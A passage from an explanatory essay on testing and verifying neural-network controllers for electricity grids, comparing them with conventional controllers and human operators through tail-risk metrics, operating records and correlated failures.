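The operator has to lead this work because no one else can observe the real grid, and nobody can take the whole grid out of service for a test. The operator also needs staff who understand AI, well-organised records of past operation, and software that lets it install new versions without disturbing other systems.

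RTE's competitions are examples of such tests. In one, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In another, the mix of power sources differed from the one in training. A third required each controller to report its confidence, so that it could warn a human operator. As of 2022, even the best entries failed in over 30% of the test scenarios. The winners combined learning with expert rules and simulated their actions before taking them, much like the runtime checks described earlier.

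Viebahn and colleagues also want tests to report the whole range of outcomes, not just the average. They discuss conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose that over 1,000 simulated days, controller A cuts off 1 MWh of demand on each of 100 days, and controller B cuts off 100 MWh on a single day. Both average 0.1 MWh per day, but over the worst 1% of days, A averages 1 MWh per day and B averages 10. The worst-case average is a better comparison for a grid operator, although it still covers only the simulated days.

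Operators must also be able to justify their actions, so they need reasons for a surprising recommendation before they follow it, and an explanation if it turns out badly. The proposed procedure doesn't include formal verification, and the two could be hard to combine. If proofs for every single-branch outage take 13 days, as estimated earlier, a company that updated its network every week would always be running a version without a complete set of proofs.

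### Are conventional controllers and people verified?

Defenders of learned control can fairly point out that nobody has verified the existing grid everywhere either. Conventional software and equipment contributed to the disturbances near Odessa and in Spain, and conventional solvers sometimes return unsafe settings. No one can test a human operator on every state of the grid, and Viebahn and colleagues list flawed judgement among the sources of error that control rooms must allow for. Requiring complete proof only for neural networks would hold them to a standard that nothing else on the grid meets.

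One reply is that simple controllers are easier to check between test points. With the governor setting mentioned earlier, a frequency error of 3 Hz produces a command for full output, so a change of 0.03 Hz moves the command by 1% of full output. Tests every 0.03 Hz would therefore determine the command to within half a per cent at every point between them. A neural network's output might spike between tests, and ruling that out takes the kind of bounding software described earlier. However, this advantage of simple controllers applies only to a single device, as the feeder with ten inverters showed.

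Conventional equipment's other advantage is its operating record. If 10,000 governors of the same type run for ten years without a certain dangerous failure, they accumulate 876 million hours of operation. By the 3/T rule, that record supports a failure rate below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided the devices fail independently and conditions stay the same. A new neural network has no such record, and retraining resets the count to zero. Engineers also chose today's voltage limits and reserves with the known faults of conventional equipment in mind.

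Identical networks are also likely to fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 inverters issues wrong commands 0.1% of the time. If their faults are independent, about one is wrong at any moment, with little effect on the grid. If all 1,000 run the same network and see the same conditions, they could all be wrong at once for almost nine hours a year. Conventional software has this weakness too, as Odessa showed, but different people in different control rooms are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

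The argument from experience gets weaker as the grid changes. TenneT expected solar farms to create new flow patterns and push its lines closer to their limits. An operator's experience comes from past conditions, just as a neural network's training data does. A governor's record on a grid full of large spinning generators is weaker evidence of how it will perform on one dominated by inverters.

A company can compare the network with the existing controller by running them side by side and recording the network's commands without carrying them out. This is safe and uses real data, but it only covers states that the existing controller produces. To test the effects of the network's commands, engineers need first a simulator and then a small part of the grid where the existing controller can take over.
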